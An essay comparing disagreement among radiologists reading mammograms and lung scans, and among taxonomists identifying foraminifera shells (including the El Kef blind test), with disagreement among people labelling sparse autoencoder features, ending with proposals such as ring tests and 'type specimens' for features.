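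The California radiologist L. Henry Garland made the whole profession aware of results like these. By Garland's figures, experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease, reported disease on 2% of the films that showed none, and contradicted themselves 20% of the time. One professor of radiology hoped Garland would drop the subject because the findings were "so morale-disturbing".

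Garland also showed that the same performance can look good or bad depending on the denominator. Suppose 10 of 100 films show disease, and a radiologist misses three of those and reports disease on two healthy ones. The error rate is 5% overall, but the radiologist has missed 30% of the films that show disease. Later checks of everyday work, where most images are normal, found errors in roughly 3% to 5% of examinations. A detection score for a feature label can mislead in the same way if few of the test texts activate the feature.

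### Ten radiologists and 150 mammograms

Elmore and colleagues (1994) had ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms, 27 from women with breast cancer confirmed under the microscope and 123 from women who showed no sign of it after three years. The radiologists knew neither the diagnoses nor the purpose of the study. The median weighted kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.47.

Debra Howard worked on the same study at Yale. The table combines figures from the 1994 paper with those in Howard's *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (1994).

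| | Lowest of the ten radiologists | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms called normal | 16% | 61% |
| Cancers correctly diagnosed | 37% | 85% |
| Women with cancer sent for immediate further tests | 74% | 96% |
| Women without cancer sent for immediate further tests | 11% | 65% |
| Biopsy recommended, all women | 9% | 31% |

Of the 27 cancers, 37% is 10 correct diagnoses and 85% is 23. The radiologists differed less in whom they sent for further tests, presumably because a radiologist can ask for more images before being ready to diagnose cancer.

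Radiologists who caught more cancers often also sent more healthy women for tests, so some of the variation between radiologists is a difference in caution. A radiologist who calls more shadows suspicious will find more cancers and raise more false alarms, even without noticing anything a stricter colleague overlooked.

The disagreement looks more serious when counted by patient than by pair of radiologists. For 25% of the women, at least one radiologist recommended a biopsy while another recommended only routine follow-up, but only 3% of comparisons between two radiologists produced such a conflict. The ten radiologists form 45 pairs, so an average of about five pairs disagreed in this way about each affected woman. Adding radiologists almost guarantees that someone will dissent, and Elmore and colleagues consider the pairwise figure the more conservative estimate.

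Radiologists could also recommend the same action for different reasons. For 9% of the women, two or more radiologists recommended a biopsy but did not all name the same breast. Counting only the recommendations would have missed this disagreement.

When the radiologists read the mammograms again five months later, they agreed more with their own earlier readings than with one another's. Howard then reports a conference where they reviewed the cases they had disagreed on. They traced the main problems to differences in what they saw, how they characterised it, and how worried they had to be before acting.

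### Whether something is there and what it is

A large collection of lung scans records some of these differences separately. Armato, McLennan and colleagues (2011), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*, describe 1,018 CT scans, each read by four experienced chest radiologists from a pool of twelve. The purpose was to give developers of diagnostic software a common set of marked images. Each scan went through two rounds:

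1. The four radiologists worked alone. They marked each lesion as a nodule of at least 3 mm, a smaller nodule, or something other than a nodule that measured at least 3 mm.
2. Each radiologist saw the other three's marks, without names, and could keep, change, delete or add marks. Nobody had to agree.

The organisers deliberately left "nodule" undefined, because they doubted that the word refers to a single kind of thing. At the end of the second round, at least one radiologist had marked 7,371 lesions as nodules. All four had called 2,562 of them nodules, or about a third. The published counts allow a finer breakdown:

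| What the four radiologists did | Lesions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All called it a nodule, in the same size category | 1,940 | 26% |
| All called it a nodule, but in different size categories | 622 | 8% |
| All marked it, but at least one did not call it a nodule | 834 | 11% |
| At least one left it unmarked | 3,975 | 54% |

In the first round, much of the disagreement in the last row may have been about whether anything was there. By the end of the second, every radiologist had inspected every nodule that a colleague had marked in the first, so leaving a lesion unmarked was usually a deliberate choice. The radiologist may have seen a spot and thought it clearly harmless, or too small to record unless it was a nodule. Armato and colleagues interpret a missing mark as an opinion that the lesion fitted none of the categories.

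The database contains only the marks from the end of the second round, so users cannot tell how many lesions a radiologist initially overlooked or how often radiologists deferred to their colleagues. It also doesn't identify which radiologist made each mark, so users cannot check whether some are consistently stricter than others.

The radiologists outlined the larger nodules with three different programs. The organisers allowed this because an earlier test had shown that outlines varied much more between radiologists than between programs.

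In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules* (2024), a study of five readers and 60 cases, most disagreements between two readers were about nodules that both had seen. The readers used guidelines that base follow-up on a nodule's size and type. Before they had software assistance, their recommendations differed in 234 of the 600 comparisons between two readers. In 172 of those, both readers had based their recommendation on the same nodule but measured it differently or assigned it to a different type.

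### Where to draw the line

Rating breast density is almost entirely a matter of degree. Radiologists choose one of four grades, and the top two count as "dense". Dense tissue makes cancers harder to see on a mammogram and raises the risk of developing one. By the mid-2010s, about half of US states required clinics to tell women how dense their breasts were, often with advice to discuss extra screening.

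At thirty US facilities, 83 radiologists rated 216,783 screening mammograms between 2011 and 2013. The share that each radiologist rated as dense ranged from 6.3% to 84.5%, and the middle half of the radiologists fell between 28.9% and 50.9%. Adjusting for patients' age, ethnicity and body mass index narrowed that middle range by only about one percentage point, so differences between patients do not explain the variation.

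Many of the women had two mammograms, on average 1.2 years apart. The classification changed between dense and not dense for 17.2% of women when different radiologists read the two mammograms, and for 10.0% when the same radiologist read both. The 10.0% is a reasonable baseline, because some breasts do change in a year and radiologists are not perfectly consistent. Changing the radiologist added about seven percentage points. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.63 between radiologists and 0.78 for the same radiologist.

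Interpretability has similar disputes, such as how often an attention head must attend to the previous token to be called a "previous-token head".

### Expectations

Radiologists looking for one thing can miss another. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five radiology studies of this effect. In the best known, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. Twenty did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it.

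Overlooking the gorilla would not have harmed a patient, but other studies in the review used findings that matter medically, such as a large breast mass on a scan taken for another reason. Finding one abnormality can also lead radiologists to stop searching too early. In one experiment, radiologists reported 75% of abnormalities when an examination had one or two, but only 41% when it had three or more.

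A patient's clinical history also affects how radiologists read her images. Elmore and colleagues tested this by giving radiologists histories, some of them false. An alarming history, such as breast symptoms or a family history of cancer, led radiologists to recommend further tests for more of the women who did not have cancer. A reassuring history led them to recommend fewer tests for women who had it. On average, the false histories led four out of ten radiologists to change an earlier diagnosis, but only one in ten to change a recommendation about biopsy, and overall accuracy stayed the same.

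The histories moved individual readings in a predictable direction, but the average did not reveal it, so checking accuracy can miss bias. Radiologists also usually read a patient's earlier reports, which makes them more likely to repeat a colleague's mistake. An interpreter who reads a feature's published label before its texts runs the same risk.

### A shared vocabulary

The American College of Radiology introduced standard assessments for mammograms in 1992, as part of a system called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). It also standardises the words for what a radiologist sees, such as the shape and margin of a mass. The National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) sets out the action that goes with each assessment:

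| Category | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More images now, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 and 2 | Negative or benign | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Another examination, typically in six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Consider a biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy or surgical consultation |

Radiologists can use the same terms and still judge an image differently. Berg, Campassi and Langenberg measured agreement on separate parts of a BI-RADS report. Kappa was 0.75 for the type of lesion, but 0.28 for the shape of a mass and 0.37 for the final assessment. The readers agreed on what to do about 47 of 86 lesions. When the same person read a lesion twice, they gave the same advice in 47 of 55 cases.

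In a comparison with an older way of interpreting mammograms, BI-RADS did not change how much radiologists agreed. With BI-RADS, they detected a smaller share of cancers, but a larger share of the women they flagged had cancer. Agreement on the assessment was lower for women with cancer, for whom a mistake would do the most harm, than for women without it (kappa 0.46 versus 0.56).

Radiologists also did not always recommend the action that BI-RADS assigns to a category. Among 11,861 women whose mammograms they called "probably benign", they recommended an early repeat examination for 40.3%, as BI-RADS intends, but immediate additional images for 36.9%. For mammograms they called suspicious, they recommended a biopsy in 48.7% of cases and more images in 38.7%. A standard label for an SAE feature could hide similar differences if people disagreed on what should follow from it.

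*Reading and decision aids* describes a vocabulary built from experiments as well as expert opinion. Researchers interviewed five expert readers about the features they looked for and refined the list using tests of perception. At a meeting, the experts agreed on names and scales for the features, then scored every feature on 150 mammograms. The researchers used those scores to decide which features to keep and how much weight to give each in predicting cancer. Interpretability researchers could copy most of this procedure, but the final step requires cases with a known diagnosis.

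### Training and experience

A shared vocabulary helps less when readers differ in experience. In the 2024 study of lung nodules, the two chest radiologists agreed more than the three trainees did, with a kappa of 0.66 against an average of 0.53 for pairs of trainees. This is what one would expect if training brings readers closer together, but it is weak evidence because the study had only one pair of specialists.

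AHRQ's *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* summarises a study led by Elmore of 24 radiologists and 8,734 screening mammograms. The share of healthy women they wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 15.9%, and from 3.5% to 7.9% after statistical adjustment. More recently trained radiologists raised two to four times as many false alarms as older ones. They may have been less skilled, or more worried about missing a cancer. False alarms alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a more cautious radiologist might also have found more cancers.

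### More than one reader

Weber's *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (1947), the editorial that accompanied Yerushalmy's paper, relayed a suggestion that at least two people read every screening film independently. To see what this could achieve, suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have the disease and, at Garland's error rates, each radiologist misses 30% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

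| Who has to flag the film | Sick people found | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, reading alone | 70 | 198 |
| Either of two radiologists | 91 | 392 |
| Both of two radiologists | 49 | 4 |

This assumes that the two radiologists make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both are likely to miss the faintest lesions, so a second reader adds less than the table suggests.

The best way to combine readings depends on the kind of disagreement. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), two panels of three radiologists each read about 1,100 chest X-rays. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, first between individual radiologists and then between the panels. They combined each panel's answers by majority vote, by counting a finding if any member reported it, or by having the members reach a consensus. These are the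 results for five of the six findings:

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any member | Consensus | Main reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Overlooked fractures |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 | What kind of abnormality it is |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Where to draw the line |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | Where to draw the line |
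| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 | All of these |

For fractures, counting a finding as present if any panel member reported it worked as well as reaching a consensus. This makes sense if the usual error is overlooking a fracture, because a member who spots one is probably right. For cloudy areas, the same rule did no better than single readers, since it lets the member with the broadest definition decide for the panel. Consensus helped most with fluid in the lungs, where the members had to agree on a threshold.

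Disagreements about feature labels probably need different remedies for the same reasons. If one rater notices that a "plural nouns" feature is active only in algebra, the others can check the texts and will probably accept the correction. If raters disagree about how many exceptions a label can have, adding raters will not settle the disagreement until they agree on a number.

### How far the comparison with features goes

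*Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, a 2026 review that also covers human radiology, points out that a discrepancy between two readings is not always an error, because errors are judged against a reference standard. Elmore and colleagues had confirmed diagnoses as their standard, but people who label SAE features usually have none.

Radiologists don't always have a biopsy either. The lung-scan collection includes a diagnosis for only 268 of its 1,018 scans, and its organisers did not match those diagnoses to particular nodules. Researchers often use the radiologists' opinions instead. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* (2026), for instance, describes a software test on this collection that counts a nodule as malignant if the radiologists' median suspicion score is at least 4 out of 5, counts it as benign if the score is at most 2, and leaves out nodules in between.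 The results show how well the software matches the radiologists on cases where their verdict was fairly clear. A feature-labelling study measures roughly the same thing when it uses human labels as the right answers.

The categories differ more, because radiologists choose from a short list written in advance, while a person labelling a feature can write anything. Choosing from a list makes agreement easier to reach and measure. The two researchers who agreed closely on the plausibility of SAE explanations also used a fixed scale, so their result does not show that interpreters agree better than radiologists.

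A patient's tumour is also the same whichever film or scanner the hospital uses, which allowed Yerushalmy to compare four kinds of film on the same chests. But a second SAE trained on the same model may not contain a feature that the first one contains, in which case an interpreter using the second SAE can't re-examine that feature.

Finally, radiologists have to recommend something, so their disagreements can be judged by whether they change the recommendation. Two radiologists may describe the edge of a mass differently, but if both recommend a biopsy of the same spot, the difference has little effect on the patient. Feature labels have no single use like this. Someone browsing a dictionary of features may not be harmed by the difference between "plural nouns" and "words ending in -s", but it may be serious for someone who plans to ablate the feature.

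## Taxonomists identifying the same specimens

Taxonomists, who classify living and fossil organisms, have to agree on the categories as well as on what belongs in them, whereas radiologists choose from an existing list. In that respect, taxonomy is closer to labelling features. Two taxonomists may name the same shell differently because one has misread it, or because they disagree about how many species there are.

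In the 1990s, four specialists examined samples from the same layers of rock in Tunisia, and only 16 species names appeared in all four reports. In a later study, 21 researchers each identified the same set of individual shells, and all 21 agreed on fewer than one in six.

### Lumpers and splitters

Lumpers are taxonomists who prefer a few broad species, and splitters are those who prefer many narrow ones. They often disagree because they define a species differently. Carrion crows are black and hooded crows are grey and black. The two interbreed where their ranges meet in Europe but look distinct everywhere else. Taxonomists can agree on every fact about these birds and still disagree about how many species there are. One who defines a species by interbreeding may count one, while another who defines it by consistent differences in appearance counts two.

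Interpreters make similar choices when they decide whether one label should cover 101 features, as "plural nouns" did in McCann's collection. A large SAE can also split some concepts into several features before an interpreter looks at them.

The choice can change more than the total. Suppose that a fossil shell comes in three slightly different forms, which disappear from the rock at different depths:

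| Layer of rock | Form A | Form B | Form C | All three as one species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm below a boundary | found | found | found | found |
| 20 cm below | absent | found | found | found |
| Just below | absent | absent | found | found |
| Just above | absent | absent | absent | absent |

A splitter would report three species that died out one after another, while a lumper would report one species that died out suddenly at the boundary.

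Splitting can also produce a gradual decline that never happened. Rare species are easy to miss, so the last specimen anyone finds is usually older than the real extinction. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect. If a form makes up 0.2% of the shells, a specialist who counts 300 has a 55% chance of missing it. If the specialist lumps three such forms into one species, the chance of missing that species is only 16%.

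### The dispute over El Kef

The Cretaceous period ended about 66 million years ago in a mass extinction. Planktonic foraminifera, single-celled organisms that drift in the sea and build tiny shells, were among the hardest-hit groups, and palaeontologists disagreed about how quickly they died out. *Hypothesis testing on the planktic foraminiferal survival model* explains that a sudden extinction would fit a large meteorite impact, while a gradual one would fit long-lasting volcanic eruptions in India.

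Much of the argument concerned El Kef in Tunisia, where the clay layer marking the boundary is about 55 cm thick, compared with 4 to 6 cm at many other sites. In 1982, Jan Smit reported that all but one species of planktonic foraminifera had died out there at the boundary, probably within 50 years. In *Extinction, Survivorship and Evolution of Planktic Foraminifera across the Cretaceous/Tertiary Boundary* (1988), Gerta Keller reported that extinctions had begun 25 cm below the boundary. She also found that about a third of the Cretaceous species continued into the younger rock above.

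Smit had seen those Cretaceous shells in the younger rock too, but thought they had washed out of older sediment and settled again. Keller, Li and MacLeod (1995), in *The Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary stratotype section at El Kef, Tunisia*, reply that chemical measurements of several species show they lived after the boundary. They also accuse Smit of "extreme lumping". At Caravaca in Spain, Smit had distinguished only about a dozen Cretaceous species and had not identified most of them to species level, while another team identified 51.

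Lumping cannot explain the whole dispute, however. Keller had identified 48 Cretaceous species at El Kef, and Liu and Olsson had identified 44 in the same samples. Despite the similar totals, Liu and Olsson inferred a sudden extinction.

### The blind test

At a 1988 conference, participants proposed that the two sides collect new samples together and have other people examine them without knowing where each came from. Robert Ginsburg of the University of Miami organised the test. Supervised by Smit and Keller, staff of the Tunisian geological survey dug trenches about a metre deep and took 60 samples, each covering about 5 cm of rock (Ginsburg, Smit and colleagues, 1997, *Blind Sample Test at el Kef*). Six unlabelled samples, three from below the boundary and three from above, went to four specialists: José Ignacio Canudo, Bruce Masters, Richard Olsson and Xabier Orue-etxebarria.

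The four specialists were independent of one another, but Canudo had already co-written a paper that described the extinction as stepwise, and Olsson had co-written the paper that inferred a sudden one. According to Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera*, the four belonged to different schools of taxonomy and held profoundly different opinions about the event.

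The four taxonomists each listed between 45 and 59 species in the Cretaceous samples. Only 16 names appeared on all four lists, little more than a third of the number on the shortest.

Both sides saw the results as support for their own view. Keller and colleagues called the pattern "remarkably similar" to the one Keller had published in 1988. Smit combined the four lists and argued that when one specialist had failed to find a species just below the boundary, another had listed it, as the Signor–Lipps effect would predict. Combining lists is a sensible way to deal with rare species, but only if the specialists use each name for the same species. The lists had so few names in common that nobody could be sure they did.

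The two predictions were also closer than one would expect from the argument. Smit expected all but one species to end at the boundary. Keller expected some to end earlier and a third to survive, but more than half to end at or near the boundary. The evidence that could separate the two accounts therefore came mostly from rare species and from shells that might have moved between layers. Keller and colleagues report that only rare species disappeared and that these species together made up less than 20% of the shells. *Interpreting Bioevents* attributes half of the observed drop in diversity at the El Kef boundary to the Signor–Lipps effect, but also holds that the decline began well before the boundary.

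### Why the test settled so little

Al-Sabouni and colleagues point out that each specialist prepared the sediment differently and looked at different shells. A difference between two lists could therefore come from the preparation, chance differences between the samples, a mistake, or different ideas of what defines each species. Preparation alone can have a large effect. Keller and colleagues found widely different proportions of the species when they used sieves with holes of 38 and 63 micrometres.

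Fossil samples are also hard to anonymise, because a specialist who recognises species that first appeared after the extinction knows that the sample comes from above the boundary. Someone evidently questioned the blinding, because *Marine Micropaleontology* published Ginsburg's *Not so blind El Kef test; reply* in December 1997.

A parallel test went much better, settling a dispute over how iridium, a metal associated with meteorites, was distributed through the rock at Gubbio in Italy. In Ginsburg's *Results of Blind Tests to Resolve Controversies*, six analysts measured iridium in 16 samples, some of them decoys from other places. The analysts had two advantages over the specialists at El Kef. They all had practically the same material, because the organisers had ground each sample to powder and divided it, and they were reporting a quantity with an agreed meaning.

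Expectations probably kept the argument going as well. Glen's *Science Observed*, in the same collection of abstracts, reports that in the debate over mass extinctions, the hypothesis a scientist had chosen predicted how they judged the evidence better than anything else did, including their field. Opponents often applied different standards to the same evidence, and they almost always left contrary findings out of their arguments.

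Later work at El Kef, with many more samples, found 67 species in the last Cretaceous rocks. Six disappeared during the final 12 metres, 46 at the boundary, and 15 may have survived it. This is closer to Smit's account than to Keller's, apart from the possible survivors. With only six samples like those in the blind test, just one species seemed to disappear early, so the test had little chance of showing how many species went extinct before the boundary.

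### Twenty-one researchers and the same shells

Al-Sabouni and colleagues removed most of these complications. They glued 600 modern shells from one sample of Atlantic sediment to slides, 300 of them larger shells and 300 from a set that included smaller ones, and gave every participant the same list of species names. Fifteen researchers identified the shells under a microscope and nine from photographs; three did both. They could consult reference books but not one another.

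| | Larger shells, microscope | Larger shells, photographs | Smaller shells included, microscope | Smaller shells included, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the consensus | 76.8% | 69.4% | 68.3% | 61.4% |

The consensus was the most common answer for each shell. The team had no independent record of the right species because empty shells contain no DNA. For some shells, only 19% of the participants gave the most common answer. Across both kinds of test, more than half of the participants agreed on 79% of the larger shells and 70% of the other set. Al-Sabouni and colleagues think the participants would have overturned some of the consensus answers if they had been able to explain their choices to one another.

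Agreement depended heavily on the species. Nearly everyone recognised *Orbulina universa*, but people gave *Neogloboquadrina pachyderma* many different names. Some confusions were between close relatives, such as *Trilobatus sacculifer* and *Trilobatus trilobus*, but many others were between species in different genera, so merging close relatives into one species would remove only part of the disagreement.

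Participants could not turn the fixed shells over, which probably made the task harder than usual. Photographs made it harder still. The three people who took both tests gave the same shell the same name only 57% to 77% of the time. An interpreter who sees the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but can't try new ones, is similarly limited to one view of it.

### Experience, training and consistency

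The participants had worked with foraminifera for between three months and 39 years, but their agreement with the consensus did not clearly increase with experience. Those who routinely counted shells agreed with it slightly more.

Two participants identified the shells again a year later. One, who had two years' experience at the start, gave the same name both times to 96% of the larger shells and 80% of the set with smaller shells. The other, who had three months' experience at the start, did so for 68% and 61%. This beginner agreed with the consensus on about 74% of the larger shells both times, so the overall scores didn't show that they had become more consistent on some species and less consistent on others.

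*Do experts make mistakes?* (Culverhouse et al., 2003) also found that people agreed with themselves more than with each other when identifying dinoflagellates, another group of plankton. Trained people repeated their own identifications 67% to 83% of the time, but consensus between people was only 43%. Experts who routinely made a particular distinction were right 84% to 95% of the time. In both studies, regular practice at the task seems to have helped more than general seniority.

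Al-Sabouni and colleagues also grouped participants into schools, based on their main teacher and that person's own teacher. People from the same school tended to give more similar answers, while self-taught participants were more likely to differ from the consensus. The evidence is limited because some schools had only one member in the experiment, but it fits the idea that teachers pass on their own view of where one species ends and the next begins.

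The same influence can make accuracy look higher than it is. In *Factors affecting consistency and accuracy in identifying modern macroperforate planktonic foraminifera* (Fenton, Baranowski and colleagues, 2018), four of the more experienced people had a median agreement of 79% on a set that included smaller shells. All four came from one school, and the reference answers came from the school's main teacher, so the 79% partly measures how well they had learned that teacher's categories. Fenton and colleagues also found that people could largely tell when they were right. Confidence in an identification and earlier knowledge of the species were the strongest predictors of accuracy, so it could be worth asking raters how sure they are of each feature label.

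### When the disagreement matters

Researchers use the mix of species in a sediment sample to estimate past sea temperatures. When Al-Sabouni and colleagues applied this method to the participants' identifications, the average estimate was 22.4 °C from the microscope test and 22.6 °C from the photographs. Both were within the method's usual error, about 1 °C, of the real figure of 21.8 °C. One participant differed greatly from the consensus on the larger shells but still produced nearly the same temperature. Participants had mostly confused species that live in similarly warm water, or species that had little weight in the calculation.

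The number of species was far less reliable. Even among participants who had named every shell, counts differed by up to nine species, because some grouped similar shells into one species and others split them into several. The counts covered almost the whole range that earlier surveys had found across the subtropical Atlantic. A researcher who combined counts by different people could therefore mistake a change of taxonomist for a real difference between two parts of the ocean.

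Disagreement about features may be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. Two interpreters could divide chemistry-related features differently but still flag the same texts as dangerous. But if they counted the chemical concepts the model represents, the answer would depend on who divided the features.

### Keys, ring tests and checklists

An identification key is a series of questions about a specimen that lead the reader to its name. Interpreters could use a similar key to choose between the labels "plural nouns" and "words ending in -s" by checking whether a feature is active on "children" and on "bus". The same result for both words would show that neither label is adequate. Interpreters would then be relying on tests that anyone can repeat instead of on a general impression.

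Taxonomists can't use an identification key properly if they can't see the features it relies on. Only a second opening on one side of the shell distinguishes *Globoturborotalita tenella* from white specimens of *G. rubescens*. That side was hidden on the slides, so Al-Sabouni and colleagues had to merge the two.

Reference works can also define species differently. The participants were asked to follow a 1989 book that was not written mainly as a guide to species, and another standard guide drew some boundaries between species differently. A website now compiles several sources without resolving their differences. Al-Sabouni and colleagues prefer the approach used for atlases of older foraminifera, in which members of different schools met to discuss each species. According to Zooniverse, a website for research with volunteers, there is a collection of more than 34,000 images of modern species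 for training both people and software.

In a ring test, an organiser sends the same specimens to several laboratories, compares their answers and reports the mistakes back. Al-Sabouni and colleagues did the first two steps. A ring test would be easier to run with features than with shells, because anyone can download an exact copy of a feature. The microscope test was confined to western Europe because shells might have come loose in the post. But a ring test can only correct mistakes if the organiser has a defensible answer. Otherwise the laboratories learn to copy the organiser, much as members of a school learn to copy their teacher.

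Checklists deal with disagreements about the categories themselves. For years, ornithologists and conservation groups used several world lists of birds, which recognised different species. In 2025, a committee that included people from the main lists published AviList, a single list of about 11,000 species. Its users can compare bird counts without first working out which list each count followed. A committee can decide whether to count the crows as one species or two, but its decision is a convention as well as a judgement about the evidence, and a later edition may reverse it.

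### A type specimen for a feature

When taxonomists name a new species, they normally choose one specimen as the type and keep it in a museum or similar collection. The name belongs to whichever species includes that specimen. If someone later splits the species, the part with the type keeps the name and the other parts need new ones. If someone merges two species, the combined species normally takes the older name.

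The type specimen does not determine which other specimens belong to the species. If the type is a shell with five chambers, one taxonomist might include shells with four to six chambers in the species, and another only those with five. Both are using the name correctly, and they can't find out who is right by looking at the type again.

A text would make a poor type for a feature, because any text activates many features. "A circular crater on the Moon" might activate one for round shapes, one for astronomy and one for adjectives. A much better type would be the SAE's parameters for the feature, along with the exact model, layer and SAE they came from. Unlike a shell, this type could be copied exactly, and anyone with a copy could calculate how active the feature is on any text.

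This would help when researchers use the same label. If "plural nouns" belonged to one published feature, a researcher who applied the label to another feature would have to argue that the two features are the same, or add something like "in algebra" to the second label. Researchers could also correct a label without losing track of the feature it described.

Researchers would still have to decide how similar a feature must be to the type to share its name. A researcher who required a cosine similarity of 0.9 between features from two SAEs, instead of Paulo and Belrose's 0.7, would recognise fewer shared features, and the type could not show which threshold was better. Comparing features from different models would be harder, because the numbers in their activations have no common meaning. Researchers could instead publish a set of texts with the type feature's activation on each one, and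 look for a feature in the other model that responds in the same way. They would then have to agree on how many of the texts could produce a different response before the feature lost the name.
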